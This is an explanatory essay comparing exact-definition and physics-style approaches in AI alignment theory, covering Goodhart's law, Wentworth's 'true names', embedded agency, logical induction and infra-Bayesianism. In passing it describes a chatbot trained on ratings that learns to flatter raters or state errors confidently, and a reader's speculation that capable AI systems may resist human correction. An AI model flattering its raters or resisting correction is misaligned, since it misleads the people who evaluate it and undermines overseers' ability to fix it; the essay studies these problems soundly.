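# Physics-Style Modelling and the Search for Exact Definitions in AI Alignment Theory

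## Two ways of building a theory

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment theorists try to understand the problem in general terms, so that what they learn might hold for systems nobody has built yet, but they disagree about what kind of theory to build. Some practise definition-finding, which means taking an informal notion, such as agent, goal or abstraction, looking for an exact mathematical statement of it, and proving theorems from that statement. Others practise physics-style modelling, which means working with simplified models and approximations, and judging a theory by quantitative predictions that they can test in experiments.

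Both approaches are much older than AI. Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation is a clear example of the search for an exact definition, and a pendulum is enough to illustrate the main ideas of physics-style modelling.

### Neural networks and the alignment problem

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function, written f(x; θ). It applies many layers of simple arithmetic to an input x, such as text converted into numbers, to produce an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. θ stands for the parameters, the function's adjustable numbers, and large models have billions of them. Their values determine whether the function produces gibberish or working computer programs.

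Nobody chooses the setting by hand. Developers collect examples and pick a loss, written L(θ): a single number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. For a language model the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. A procedure called gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

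θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their length. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physics-like theory of training called "learning mechanics". It points out that nothing in this procedure is hidden, since a researcher can record every parameter and every gradient. The paper attributes the difficulty to complexity. The rule fits on one line, but it acts on a huge number of interacting quantities at once, and a full record of them does not yet explain what the network has learned.

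Gradient descent only lowers the loss, which is a problem for alignment because what designers want, such as honest and useful answers, is not a number that a computer can evaluate. They have to train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Suppose a company pays people to rate a chatbot's answers and trains the network to earn high ratings. Ratings track usefulness as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. But an answer can also earn a high rating by flattering the rater, or by stating an error so confidently that the rater misses it, and training strengthens whatever earned the rating. A high rating is therefore only indirect evidence that an answer is useful. How much this matters depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how hard the search pushes the proxy towards its maximum. A little pressure may mostly produce better answers, but more can lead to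 answers that score well and that no designer would have wanted.

Parameters, gradients and loss have exact meanings, but "goal", "intend" and "want" have no mathematical meaning that everyone accepts. Roughly speaking, definition-finders start with words like these, while physics-style modellers start with the quantities they can already measure.

### Turing's definition of computation

Mathematicians of the early 1930s also had no exact definition of an important term, an "effective method" for solving a problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from the person following it. Long multiplication is an example.

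This description is good enough for recognising an effective method, but it is of little help in proving that a problem has none, because such a proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. One famous problem turned out to need such a proof. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann said that the main problem of mathematical logic was to find an effective method for deciding whether a given formula of a certain basic logic is provable. They expected that a method existed.

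Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began with a person doing sums on squared paper. The person can use only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance and has a limited number of relevant states of mind. The next step depends only on the present state of mind and the symbols in view. Turing reduced this process to a machine with a paper tape, which is always in one of finitely many conditions and reads one square at a time. For each pair of condition and symbol, a finite table lists what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing defined a number as computable if some such machine can keep printing its digits for ever.

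The definition made a new kind of theorem possible. A finite table can be coded as a whole number, so one machine can take the description of another as its input. Some machines print digits for ever and others get stuck. Turing asked whether a machine D could take the code number of any machine and always decide correctly which of the two it would do. Suppose D exists. Then a machine H could go through the whole numbers in order, use D to pick out the codes of machines that print for ever, and print the first digit of the first such machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. H never gets stuck, because each stage takes finitely many steps. But H eventually reaches its own code number. D must classify H as a machine that prints for ever, so H must work out its own digit at the position it is trying to fill, which requires already having worked out that digit. H therefore gets stuck,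 which is a contradiction, so D cannot exist.

Turing used results of this kind to show that no machine can decide which formulas of Hilbert's logic are provable. Alonzo Church had published the same conclusion a few months earlier, using a different definition. Hilbert and Ackermann removed their hopeful sentence from the next edition of their book.

Turing proved that no *machine* can do the job. The conclusion that no *effective method* can do it also depends on an unproved assumption, that his definition fits the informal notion of an effective method. Turing acknowledged that all arguments for this fit are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". Many logicians were persuaded by the agreement between very different definitions. Church had proposed two, one based on repeated substitution of symbols and one on recursion, in which a function's later values come from its earlier ones. Neither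 resembles a machine with a tape, yet both pick out exactly the same functions as Turing's definition, and every serious rival since has done the same.

The logician Georg Kreisel questioned the argument from agreement in 1965, asking what rules out a systematic error that all the definitions share. The primitive recursive functions, a large class that Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, had been an earlier plausible candidate for everything a person could calculate by rote, but in 1928 Ackermann described a function that a person can calculate by rote and that lies outside the class. Agreement also didn't persuade everyone at the time. According to Church, Kurt Gödel thought Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Gödel seems to have been persuaded only when he saw Turing's analysis of the person with the pencil. Emil Post complained in 1936 that presenting such a proposal as a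 definition hides the fact that it is a hypothesis that needs continual checking. Post's point applies to any definition of this kind, including the exact accounts of goals or agency that some alignment theorists hope to find, which John Wentworth, one of them, calls "true names".

### The pendulum

A weight swings on the end of a string. To find how long one full swing takes (the period, T), physicists first replace the real object with a toy model, a system so simplified that they can solve it or inspect it completely. The weight becomes a point, the string becomes a rigid rod of length L with no mass, and the air disappears. If θ is now the angle from the vertical and g the acceleration due to gravity, Newton's laws give

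d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Solving this equation still involves an integral that can't be expressed in elementary functions. For small angles in radians, though, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Replacing sin θ with θ makes the equation easy to solve and gives the textbook formula for the period, T₀ = 2π√(L/g). A pendulum one metre long has a period of about two seconds.

The formula omits the size of the swing, which is strictly wrong because wider swings take longer. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, credit Bernoulli with the first correction, in 1749, which multiplies T₀ by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the largest angle the pendulum reaches. More terms follow, starting with 11θ₀⁴/3072. Each percentage below is a share of T₀.

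| Largest angle | First correction | Next term | Exact lengthening of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.76% | 0.005% | 0.77% |
| 45° | 3.9% | 0.14% | 4.0% |
| 90° | 15.4% | 2.2% | 18.0% |

Bernoulli's formula is a controlled approximation, meaning that physicists can estimate its error and reduce it by adding further terms. The next term is negligible at 20°, but at 90° it exceeds two per cent, and the first correction falls well short of the exact value. A physicist who didn't have the exact value could still predict this shortfall from the size of the omitted term. The direction of the error is also known, since a shortened series always gives too short a period, as *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (2007) notes. Physicists treat such knowledge as part of the result. Burgess (1998), in *An Ode to Effective Lagrangians*, calls a careful assessment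 of the theoretical error a key part of any good prediction.

A theory's regime of validity is the range of conditions in which its predictions hold. Its boundary depends on the accuracy required. Lima and Arun find that the textbook formula keeps the error below 0.1% up to about 7°, and Bernoulli's does so up to about 41°. Far outside the regime, adding terms stops helping. As the starting position approaches the point straight above the pivot, the true period grows without limit, but Bernoulli's formula gives about 1.6 times T₀ there, and any finite number of further terms would still give a finite answer.

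The toy model also leaves out air resistance. The series cannot reveal this error, which comes from the model and not from the approximation. Lima and Arun compared earlier stopwatch measurements with the exact curve and found that the measurements drifted away from it above about 35°, which they attributed to air drag. They then hung a lead cylinder on 1.5 metres of cotton sewing thread, timed it with a laser and a light sensor, and got results much closer to the curve at angles up to 90°. Algebra on the equation above could not have exposed this problem, so finding it required an experiment.

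The pendulum formula is a small example of an effective theory, one that describes a system at one level of detail and within a stated range of conditions. It includes length and gravity but leaves out the atoms of the string. An effective theory does not require a more detailed theory beneath it. *Emergence* (2025) gives the example of thermodynamics, which is useful to engineers whether or not they have an atomic description of their materials. Some effective theories also contain an estimate of where they will break down. One was Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak nuclear force, whose breakdown pointed to new physics that turned out to be the electroweak theory, as *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?* (2025) recounts.

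### What proof is for

Mathematicians have also disagreed about how much rigour a theory needs, and when. By the early 1990s theoretical physicists, Edward Witten above all, were using physicists' methods to produce striking mathematical claims, often without proofs. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn proposed a way for mathematics to accommodate such work. They used "theoretical" for speculative and intuitive work, as physicists do, and "rigorous" for the work of proving. They argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for the natural sciences, because it makes claims reliable and the effort of finding it often turns up something new. Speculation without proof had done damage before, they argued, and in their account the Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant guesses.

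As a remedy, they proposed that an author without a complete proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and leave a major share of the credit to whoever supplies the proof. Otherwise a field can die, because few people will spend years proving what somebody else has already claimed. One of their examples was William Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the possible shapes of certain three-dimensional spaces. They wrote that its full proof had never appeared and that the claim had become a roadblock for many researchers.

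In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston replied that Jaffe and Quinn had started from the wrong question. He argued that mathematicians' task is to advance human understanding of mathematics, not to fill a quota of theorems, and that proof is one means to that end. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours suffice for any map relied on a massive computer calculation and caused controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected people's desire to understand why it was true.

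Thurston also drew on his own experience. As a young man he proved several major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in respectable papers. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although plenty of good questions remained. Thurston blamed papers that were too hard to learn from and a system that rewards people only for new theorems. With geometrization, he put his effort into notes and lectures that would help others think about the subject. He did not ask for a weaker standard of proof, and he maintained that his own proof had been complete and had stood up to scrutiny. *On proof and progress* is often quoted as a general philosophy of mathematics, but *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that Thurston was also defending his own work in it.

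The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both wanted careful proofs, but they differed over whether proof is the end product or a means to it. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn also allowed that a way of working that harms mathematics may be entirely appropriate in physics.

Alignment theory has no settled place on that map, and in practice its styles mix, as they did in the older cases. Turing arrived at an exact definition by thinking about what a person does with pencil and paper. Physicists use the pendulum's exact solution to check their approximations. Jaffe and Quinn describe a school of mathematical physicists who took their questions from physics and answered them with full proofs. Simon and colleagues want a theory of neural networks from first principles, even though the research they build on prioritises accurate predictions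 of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case guarantees. *Is AI Physical?*, an essay from about January 2025, encourages AI safety researchers to be as comfortable with approximation as physicists are, but also warns them against letting any one discipline decide so early what counts as good science.

The two approaches still differ over which standard a theory must meet first. A definition-finder wants to know whether a proposed definition of "goal" captures what people mean by the word, since theorems about the wrong notion would not help. A physics-style modeller wants to know whether a formula predicts what experimenters measure, and over what range, and is content to leave "goal" vague in the meantime. They can therefore disagree about whether the same unfinished work is progress. Examples include an elegant definition of agency that nobody knows how to measure in a trained network,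 and a formula that predicts a network's loss to within one per cent but has no proof behind it.

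## The case for finding exact definitions first

John Wentworth argues for starting with definitions because of how proxies behave under optimization pressure. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, an essay for newcomers to alignment, Wentworth begins with a deliberately crude plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI system to bring about the good ones. People will sometimes label a bad outcome as good because it looks good to them, as raters do with a flattering chatbot. Even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that agrees with the labels only in situations like those in training. Wentworth's example is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who use condoms.

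Both faults are easy to miss because the results look fine until the optimization pressure rises. Wentworth retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, it produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight, it produced nails that were more like lumps of steel. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

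Wentworth thinks some mathematical formulations keep capturing the intended concept no matter how hard a system optimizes for them. He calls these formulations "true names" and wants to find them for the concepts on which alignment depends. He disagrees with the many people who conclude that every target is an imperfect proxy and will fail under enough optimization.

### The radio leak

Wentworth's main example comes from engineering. A secure device gives off a faint radio signal, and its designers don't want an eavesdropper to learn anything from it about the device's internal signals. They design the device so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals. But correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so an eavesdropper can still exploit a nonlinear relationship between them.

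A small case is enough to show the problem. Let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero, because the covariance is

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0.

Yet Y reveals whether X is zero. An eavesdropper without a receiver guesses X correctly one time in three. With a receiver, the eavesdropper is right every time when Y is 0 and half the time when Y is 1, or two times in three overall.

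Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, picks up relationships of every shape. Its definition is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

and it gives the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Here the uncertainty about X starts at log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Once Y is known, no uncertainty remains if Y is 0, and one bit remains if Y is 1, which happens two-thirds of the time. That leaves 0.667 bits on average, so the radio has leaked 0.918 bits, more than half of what there was to know.

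Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are statistically independent, and in that case no calculation on Y can improve a guess about X. Designers who achieve zero mutual information therefore don't have to worry about how clever the eavesdropper is, unlike designers who settle for zero correlation. Wentworth defines a true name as a formulation with this property, one "sufficiently robust that one can apply lots of optimization pressure" without breaking it.

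The designers still have to apply the formula to the right variables. One reader of the essay pointed out that a radio signal can have zero mutual information with a secret key and still reveal the key to someone who also monitors the device's electricity use. Suppose the key is a random bit K, electricity use reveals an independent random bit E, and the radio sends 0 if K and E agree and 1 if they differ. Either observation alone reveals nothing about K, but the two together determine it. Mutual information covers this case too, if the designers identify everything the eavesdropper can observe and calculate the mutual information between K and all of those observations together.

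### Approximation and generalization

Another reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information or achieve it. Confirming it would require knowing the probabilities exactly, which would take an infinite sample. Suppose two unconnected fair coins are flipped three times each, and both land heads, heads, tails. The true mutual information between them is zero, but calculating it from those three pairs of flips gives 0.918 bits, as large as the leak in the radio example. Nobody can achieve it because gravity alone links any two objects, and there is no chance that other influences will cancel that link perfectly.

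Wentworth replied that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let u be the true utility, meaning how good each option really is, and let u′ be a proxy that is always within ε of it. Call the truly best option a* and the option that maximizes the proxy a′. Then

u(a′) > u′(a′) − ε ≥ u′(a*) − ε > u(a*) − 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a′ has the highest proxy score. The option that maximizes the proxy is therefore less than 2ε worse than the best option, however powerful the search. For example, if errors stay below 3 points on a 100-point scale, the proxy might give the best option, worth 80, a score of 77.2 and give another option, worth 74.5, a score of 77.3. Choosing the second option loses 5.5 points, and the loss is always less than 6.

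Wentworth writes that "Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation." The dangerous proxies are accurate in a familiar region but badly wrong outside it, and optimization tends to lead outside it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy counts only x. The table shows one possible search starting from (3, 3).

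| State (x, y) | Proxy, x | True utility, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The proxy increases at every step, while true utility rises at first and then falls well below its starting value. Adding 3 to the proxy would not change its ranking of states, but would make it an exact estimate of true utility as long as y stays at 3. Someone who checked the estimate only near the starting point would find no error, but in the last row the estimate is 7.25 and true utility is 4.25.

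Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who devised this kind of model in 2020, proved that a search converging on the proxy's maximum drives every feature the proxy ignores to its lowest possible value. This doesn't always leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. From (2, 2), where true utility is 4, the same search ends at 4.25. Neth shows that people do end up worse off if some ignored feature starts above its minimum and matters so much that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The result doesn't cover how fast the search reaches its end, so a proxy may be useful for a long time before it does harm. Neth notes that experimenters have seen similar curves in reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model.

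The 2ε argument therefore shifts the difficulty to knowing that the error is small everywhere. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* derives related bounds for approximate rewards, and one reader replied that uniform bounds, which hold in every case, seem very unrealistic. Developers can check a proxy on cases they have seen, but a powerful search may settle on one that nobody has seen.

Wentworth's demand allows more approximation than the phrase "exact definition" suggests. Wentworth originally asked for "precise" formulations, but changed the word to "robust" after agreeing with a reader that precision was not what made true names valuable. Wentworth's examples of true names include temperature, pressure and electric charge, which physicists measure only approximately, and the essay's "acid test" for a true name requires experiments as well as proofs. A physicist could restate the complaint about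 proxies in terms of regimes of validity. The textbook pendulum formula is safe to use for small swings, but it would mislead a machine that searched all possible swings for the one whose period differed most from the formula.

### What a proof can secure

The critic was not satisfied, because the 2ε argument does not explain how anyone could measure mutual information from a finite sample, even roughly. Wentworth answered with a comparison to the halting problem. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will run for ever, yet programmers routinely write programs that halt, because they can choose designs they know how to analyse. The critic replied that programmers can read their code, whereas anyone studying a physical device has only finitely many observations of a black box. A third participant thought this went too far, since engineers know a good deal about how their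 hardware works and read "zero" as "zero within some tolerance". A thick enough lead wall meets that standard, at least against an adversary of ordinary intelligence and resources.

Tolerances make sense for mutual information in a way that they don't for correlation. By Pinsker's inequality, a leak of a millionth of a bit can raise an eavesdropper's chance of guessing X by at most about 0.06 percentage points, whatever method the eavesdropper uses. In the earlier example, that chance could double even with a correlation of exactly zero. Designers can therefore aim for zero mutual information, miss it slightly and still know how much protection they have. One commenter made the same point, calling it the right target even if nobody can hit it. But small leaks can add up. A device that leaked a millionth of a bit about the same key every second might leak as much as 32 bits in a year, so the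 tolerance has to cover everything the eavesdropper records.

The most careful defence in the discussion came from a commenter who distinguished two ways a secure device can fail. The designers may overlook a channel, such as vibrations or magnetic coupling between components, or they may know about a channel but fail to foresee how an adversary could exploit it. A true name deals with unforeseen methods, because a proof about mutual information covers all of them. It helps only indirectly with overlooked channels, by giving the designers a definite question to ask about each component. The commenter conceded that the defence would fail if true names were meant to make a physical system secure against unlimited optimization. Wentworth broadly agreed, and added that a proof from stated assumptions is useful even when its conclusion is false in practice. If the proof is valid, one of the assumptions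 must be wrong, and the designers have learned of something they had missed.

People have also built robust systems without any theory. Competitive markets and reputations solved the problem of useless nails long before economists could describe markets mathematically, and the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key for each message, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. *Why Agent Foundations?* accepts that alignment might succeed by a similar accident. But Wentworth worries that people also got markets and encryption wrong, repeatedly and often disastrously, and could not easily tell which parts of a working system were essential. An alignment failure might look like success until it was too late to correct.

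To apply the method to alignment, theorists would need true names for things that are harder to formalize than radio signals. A true name for human values would deal with the faulty labels, and so might a reliable "pointer" to those values, a procedure that picks them out without listing them. True names for "optimizer" and "goal" might let researchers inspect a trained network for unintended goals. These concepts depend on others. To say mathematically that Alice wants an apple, a theorist might give Alice a utility function, whose natural inputs are variables in Alice's model of the world. The theorist then has to explain what makes one of those variables refer to an actual apple. Wentworth's list of wanted definitions therefore includes world models, abstraction and counterfactuals as well as optimization and goals, and Wentworth's later work on "natural latents" tries to define abstraction.

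### Agents that are part of their world

The list also includes "embeddedness", the subject of a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* (2019). They argue that every real agent is part of the world it acts on, and that the standard mathematical model of an agent leaves this out.

Demski and Garrabrant's example of the standard model is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an unknown environment. It assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, updates the probabilities as observations arrive, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They compare it to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Their other character,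 Emmy, lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed controller and screen, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same material as everything else.

AIXI learns by ruling out hypotheses until the true one, or something equivalent, dominates. Emmy cannot learn this way because she is smaller than the world that contains her, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. When the truth is missing from a learner's hypotheses, many of the usual guarantees of learning theory no longer apply. The learner's probabilities can swing back and forth for ever, and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad.

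Self-knowledge causes a stranger problem, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a program that has access to its own source code and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If the program found a proof of P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the program would not be taking the $10. The program can use its source code to prove that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore proves P and takes the $5.

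Adding some uncertainty does not reliably help. An agent might know that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It would then judge the right-hand path by what happens to damaged agents, and might keep turning left for that reason alone.

Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future AI systems to lose money in this way, and they say they are not trying to link each puzzle to a particular accident. They argue that a theory of choice should explain what it means to consider an action one will not take, and that the available theories cannot do so for an agent that can reason about itself. They accept that a computer scientist can learn from a model nobody could run, but they think Emmy's problems differ in kind from AIXI's, so an approximation to AIXI that needs less computation would not solve them. They describe the separation of agent from world as an approximation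 that is especially likely to break down as AI systems become smarter, and they doubt that developers will clear up these confusions in the ordinary course of building more capable systems. That is a forecast, and the survey leaves the full argument for it to other work. The puzzles establish more firmly that the standard definition of an agent does not cover the agents people are likely to build.

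### Kosoy's mathematical programme

Vanessa Kosoy also starts from the gaps in AIXI. AIXI needs unlimited computation. Its goals also concern only its own observations, so it cannot represent an agent that cares how many people have malaria, whether or not the agent ever sees them. Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that fills such gaps. One part of the programme is infra-Bayesianism, which extends probability theory to agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world.

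Kosoy describes a mathematical approach to alignment as building mathematical models relevant to alignment, agency or learning and looking for non-trivial theorems, or at least conjectures, about them. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says the eventual aim is to prove formally that alignment methods work "under clear, well-defined assumptions".

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives three reasons for wanting such proofs, and the main one comes from cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure replaces a long chain of informal steps, any of which might hide a mistake, with a list of assumptions that people can examine one at a time. It does not protect a user whose password is a birthday. Some of the assumptions will be about physics or human psychology, and mathematicians cannot check those alone.

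Kosoy also argues that experiments alone give little confidence about new kinds of system or much larger ones. In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Altair made the stronger claim that nobody can experiment on powerful agents because they do not exist yet. Kosoy leaves more room for experiment, holding that theory and data together can support such extrapolation even when the theory alone makes no numerical predictions. The last reason to seek a theory is that it supplies useful concepts. An engineer who understands heat, work and entropy will think more clearly about engines even without calculating anything.

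Kosoy also argues for studying every basic question about agency, including those with no obvious link to safety. If an AI system lacks some aspect of agency that theorists do not understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AI. If the system has that aspect, nobody understands an important part of how it works, and it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. The argument assumes that partial understanding, testing and correction will usually miss that target. People can sometimes hit a small target before they have the theory, as they did with the one-time pad, though a cipher is far simpler than an agent.

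Putting definitions first also takes time. In 2023, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the programme would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether one would come soon enough, with most of the work still to be done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for years the best-known advocate of agent foundations, came to think too little time was left for it to have much effect.

One reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that the need for exact definitions depends on how strongly AI systems will resist human correction as they become more capable, which is unknown. If the resistance is weak, ordinary training may be enough. If it is moderate, developers will need better ways of supervising systems and detecting bad behaviour. Only if it is very strong would they need exact definitions, or "true names", before they could proceed safely.

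## What the search for definitions has proved

Some of the notions on Wentworth's and Kosoy's lists already have exact definitions. Emmy, the agent who lives inside the world she acts on, has to form opinions about calculations she hasn't finished, which logical induction deals with. She also has to act sensibly when none of her hypotheses is true, which infra-Bayesianism addresses. It would help if her concepts matched those of other minds, and natural latents address that. Theorists have proved a good deal about all three, but nobody appears to have applied any of them to a trained neural network.

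### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic a true statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. For anyone who hasn't calculated the digit, 10% would be a more sensible estimate.

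In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues define good reasoning in this situation by treating probabilities as prices. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. Pₙ(φ) is the price on day n. A slow "deductive process", such as a community of mathematicians, publishes more theorems each day. Traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader's strategy must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time to work out the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

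A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Each day, the theorems published so far allow a range of possible values for a trader's holdings. The trader exploits the prices if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

A reasoner who priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail the test. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the sentence was proved, every further share would earn 50 cents. The test also applies to sentences that no proof will ever settle. Suppose the theorems show that φ or ψ is true, but neither can be proved individually. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 whichever sentence is true, so a reasoner who kept offering those prices would lose without limit.

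Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices in order to handle self-referential sentences. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would gain by buying it below 50 cents, when it is true, and by selling it above 50 cents, when it is false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which they stopped trading. When orders vary continuously, there is always a price between one at which a trader buys and one at which the trader sells where the trader does neither.

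The main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that meets this definition, and the proof includes an algorithm for producing it. The proofs of other results describe a trader who would profit if the result were false. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and running it on input n takes far longer than n days. Let φₙ be the claim that its output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. If Pₙ(φₙ) kept dropping below 1 − ε, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the program to finish, collect a profit of at least ε, and start again. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so Pₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. The reasoner therefore comes to trust the pattern long before the individual cases are proved. By similar arguments, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of every sentence converges and that the final prices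 obey the laws of probability. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner also gives "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n.

These theorems guarantee good prices eventually but give no useful limit on how long that takes. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop a reasoner from being a logical inductor, so a reasoner could post arbitrary prices for its first trillion days and still qualify. In physics terms, the theory has a regime of validity but no estimate of where it starts. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about.

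Some of this is probably unavoidable. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel show that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic give values that no program can compute, and that the most natural way of weakening the requirements does not help. A logical inductor avoids this problem by computing approximate prices each day, which become fully consistent only in the limit.

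Nobody appears to have checked the main theorem by computer. Computer-checked proofs do exist for a neighbouring topic that Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI safety*, cooperation between programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will find this proof and cooperate, rather than wait for each other for ever. Duclaux and colleagues have verified results of this kind in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Levine suggests that logical induction could give a program like FairBot some confidence in its opponent while it is still searching for a proof.

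### Infra-Bayesianism

A logical inductor still assigns a single probability to each claim. Kosoy and Alexander Appel dropped this requirement in *Infra-Bayesianism*, a sequence of posts that began in 2020. An agent whose hypotheses do not include the true world may know some regularities in that world but have no basis for assigning probabilities to everything else about it. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

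In the simplest version, an agent's belief is a convex set C of probability distributions, where "convex" means that C also contains every mixture of its members. The agent values an action a by its worst case,

V(a) = min over μ in C of E_μ[reward from a],

and chooses the action with the highest value.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are either all black or all yellow, and the agent has no idea which. This is a variant of an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. The agent's belief consists of the two corresponding distributions and the mixtures between them. Expected reward on a mixture always lies between its values on the two distributions, so the agent needs to check only those two. The table gives the expected winnings, in dollars, from four bets that each pay $1.

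| Bet wins on | Others all black | Others all yellow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent chooses the bet on red from the first two bets and the bet on black or yellow from the last two. A Bayesian agent could not strictly prefer both, because it would hold a single probability for "all black". It would strictly prefer red only if that probability were below one half, and black or yellow only if it were above one half.

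Learning from observations is harder. Suppose the agent plans to bet on black or yellow, but before it bets, someone reveals that the ball is not yellow. If the agent conditions each distribution on this news, the chances of red and black become either 1/3 and 2/3 or 1 and 0, depending on the distribution. Judging by the worst case, the agent now switches to the bet that includes red, against its plan.

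Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents the reversal by keeping a record of what the excluded outcome was worth. Under each distribution, the agent adds what a bet can still win to what it would have won on yellow. For the bet on black or yellow, the total is 2/3 + 0 if the other balls are black and 0 + 2/3 if they are yellow, so its worst case is still 2/3. For red or yellow, the totals are 1/3 + 0 and 1/3 + 2/3, with a worst case of 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that its choice now depends on winnings it knows it will not receive. In the full theory, each member of a belief is therefore a pair of a measure over what can still happen and a constant for what no longer can.

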